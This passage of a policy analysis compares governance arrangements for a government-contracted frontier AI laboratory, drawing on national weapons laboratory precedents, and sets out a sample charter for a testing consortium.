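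The value of this review is hard to measure, because much of the record is secret and errors that reviewers catch early never become visible failures. The cost is also hard to isolate. Livermore's contract extension works out to about $4.4 billion a year, but the review itself must cost far less, since most of that money pays for work the government would want from some laboratory anyway.

The two laboratories have not had fully separate owners. The University of California is a member of both operators, and from 2007 to 2018 the same firms were partners at both sites. The independence of the review has therefore depended more on separate staffs and directors than on separate owners.

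Companies A and B could run one laboratory and C and D another. Each laboratory could try to reproduce the other's results and look for dangerous abilities the other had missed. The agency could compare their costs and turn to the other team if one performed badly.

However, nuclear weapons designs belong to the government, so neither weapons laboratory loses customers when the other reads its work. Reviewers from C and D, by contrast, would see their competitors' training methods. The AI laboratories could exchange only finished models, but then the reviewers would miss many mistakes in the training itself. With two laboratories, the agency would also have to buy a second set of chips or settle for smaller training runs.

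### A narrower job, and Hassabis's standards body

If the laboratory were limited to testing, security or shared computing, its members would have to share fewer secrets and would face less antitrust risk. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites a 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was very unlikely to reduce competition. The statement was not binding, but the same reasoning could apply to much safety testing.

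In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with a similarly narrow job. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

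Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the developers about the early tests but later write "held-out" tests that the developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

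Such a body would differ from a laboratory operator in several ways:

- **Work.** An operator does research for an agency. The standards body would judge companies' products.
- **Money.** The government pays an operator, while the companies would pay for the standards body.
- **Control.** An operator's members own it and appoint its board. On Hassabis's plan, the companies would hold a minority of the seats.
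- **Replacement.** An agency can give an operator's contract to another team, but a standards body would normally have no competitor.

Hassabis wants the body to involve the national laboratories in national security tests, so a contractor-run AI laboratory could do some of the body's testing.

The federal version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan to create their own body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027.

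FINRA's record shows the danger of relying on the industry's money. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. It also cites a consulting firm's study, which found that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokerages as "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although by the firm's count at least 13 qualified. The firm advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records.

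The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts voluntary testing as a pragmatic start but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further and from the first day give a federal agency the power to block models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. An agency with that power would depend less on the companies' goodwill, though it would still need experts whom the companies also want to hire.

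The main weakness of a narrow job is that a government wanting its own frontier model would still have to find someone to train it.

### One company as operator

An agency could also choose a single AI company to run the laboratory and buy access to other companies' models under ordinary contracts. Honeywell's sole ownership of Sandia's operator is the nearest precedent for this kind of management. Los Alamos is a precedent for the supply contracts, because it runs OpenAI's models although OpenAI owns no part of the laboratory's operator.

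Choosing a single company by competition to run the laboratory would avoid votes between rivals, and the operator could use its own training methods without showing them to a competitor. It would have a strong reason to make the laboratory succeed, because it alone would get the credit. The losing companies would remain independent and could bid next time.

The main weakness of having one company run the laboratory is favoritism. Company A, as operator, might choose its own model for a job that Company B's would do better, or learn about B's next product while testing it. B might then supply only models it already sold to the public. The agency would need a firewall like the one at United Launch Alliance, and agency staff would have to compare A's model with the others. A would also become harder to replace over time, as Sandia's long contract suggests.

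### How the arrangements compare

The ratings in the table apply when all the companies compete in frontier AI. They are judgments, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements with frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Deadlock | Withheld effort | Leakage of secrets | Antitrust exposure | Future competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partnership of rivals | High risk | High risk | High risk | High | Weak if every capable company joins |
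| Nonprofit with subcontractors | Low risk | High risk | Medium risk | Medium | Fairly strong, since another nonprofit could hire the same companies |
| Two laboratories | Medium risk within each | Medium risk, since the agency can compare results | High risk if reviewers see methods | Medium | Strong while both teams last |
| Rivals jointly run a testing laboratory | Medium risk | Lower risk | Medium risk | Lower, unless the tests exclude competitors | Fairly strong, since others can learn to test |
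| One company as operator | Low risk | Low risk for the operator, high for suppliers | Medium risk, mainly for suppliers | Low | Strong at first, weaker as the operator gains experience |

For frontier training, a single operator looks better than an equal partnership on every criterion except perhaps future competition, which depends on how often the agency reopens the contract. No company should be in charge of testing, because each would be judging its competitors. Nonprofit control and a narrow job for the operator would work better together than either would alone.

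### A charter for a testing laboratory

Suppose a nonprofit institute, N, forms a joint company with AI companies A, B and C. The joint company tests models for dangerous abilities under a contract with a federal agency, and does not train frontier models or sell anything commercially. The table outlines its charter.

| Subject | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | N appoints three of six voting governors, including the chair, who breaks ties. A, B and C appoint one each. | Livermore, except that three rivals replace Bechtel |
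| Recusal | Only N's governors vote on test methods, pass marks and results. | New |
| Access | Separate teams and networks handle each developer's model, and outsiders get the same service as members. | United Launch Alliance |
| Secrecy | Everything a developer submits stays confidential for ten years, whether or not anyone marked it. | Livermore's ten years; the automatic protection is new |
| Inspection | Members may audit the accounts. Only a federal compliance officer may inspect all the test files. | Livermore's right, narrowed; United Launch Alliance's officer |
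| Cooling-off | Borrowed staff who see a competitor's results stay off competing products for a year. | United Launch Alliance |
| Pay | The companies recover their costs but earn no fee. | Texas A&M's subcontract at Livermore |
| Exit | A company may leave on 12 months' notice. N needs the agency's consent. | The University of California's old contracts; new for a joint company |

N would control ordinary votes, as the university does at Livermore, so the companies could not deadlock over the budget or the choice of director. Changing the laboratory's purpose would need every member's consent, as it does at Livermore, so N and two of the companies could not turn the laboratory into a training laboratory if the third objected.

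The recusal rule has to cover all three companies. If only A's governor stepped aside when the laboratory tested A's model, the governors from B and C would still take part, and their companies could gain if A failed. Livermore's quorum of four would also have to fall to three for decisions about tests, since only N's governors would take part.

Appeals also need a new procedure, because Livermore's would have the chief executives of three rivals discussing one company's unreleased model. Under the charter, A could instead appeal to a technical reviewer chosen by the agency, and the result would stand until the reviewer decided.

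A might submit a model 30 days before release. The laboratory's permanent staff would query it through an interface while the weights stayed on A's machines. If they needed to examine its internal workings, A would load the weights onto an isolated computer. The staff would report to A, the agency and N's governors. B and C would learn only of a danger that their own models might share, from a summary that left out A's methods, as a clean team's summary would.

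Researchers on loan from a member company could help write tests, but the laboratory would not use those tests on that company's model, because the researchers could tell colleagues what to expect. Each company would therefore face some questions that none of its own people had seen. This rule would be new, although it follows from Hassabis's idea of held-out tests.

The charter could also copy Livermore's twelve-month limit on recruiting assigned staff. That clause lets a member hire someone who approaches it first, answers a public advertisement or has already lost their job. These exceptions should make the limit easier to defend under antitrust law.

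### Where the charter could still fail

The laboratory would depend on models that the companies chose to submit. A company that expected its model to fail could give notice that it was leaving and release the model. The agreement could require it to keep submitting models during the notice period, but unless a law backed the tests, neither N nor the agency could block the release of a model that failed. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not change this, because it is voluntary and carries no penalties, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

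The accord also calls for each developer to work with an independent external evaluator. A laboratory partly owned by A might not count as independent, even if A's governor never voted on a test. A developer outside the consortium would also doubt the laboratory's independence, particularly if the government began to buy only models that had passed its tests.

N might also defer to the companies without any vote. Its staff would need to understand the newest models, and many people with that knowledge have worked for A, B or C or hope to. A tester who expects to apply for a job at A next year has a reason to judge A's model leniently. Higher pay and long contracts would reduce that temptation, but the companies could probably still outbid the laboratory for anyone they badly wanted.

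Finally, the companies might see no point in joining. Under the charter, each would get one vote in six, no fee and no say over the tests. They could instead lend staff and submit models under ordinary contracts, leaving N as the sole owner. That would remove most doubts about independence, so the agency would need a specific reason to offer the companies membership, such as a guarantee or a long-term commitment of staff that they would not give as subcontractors.
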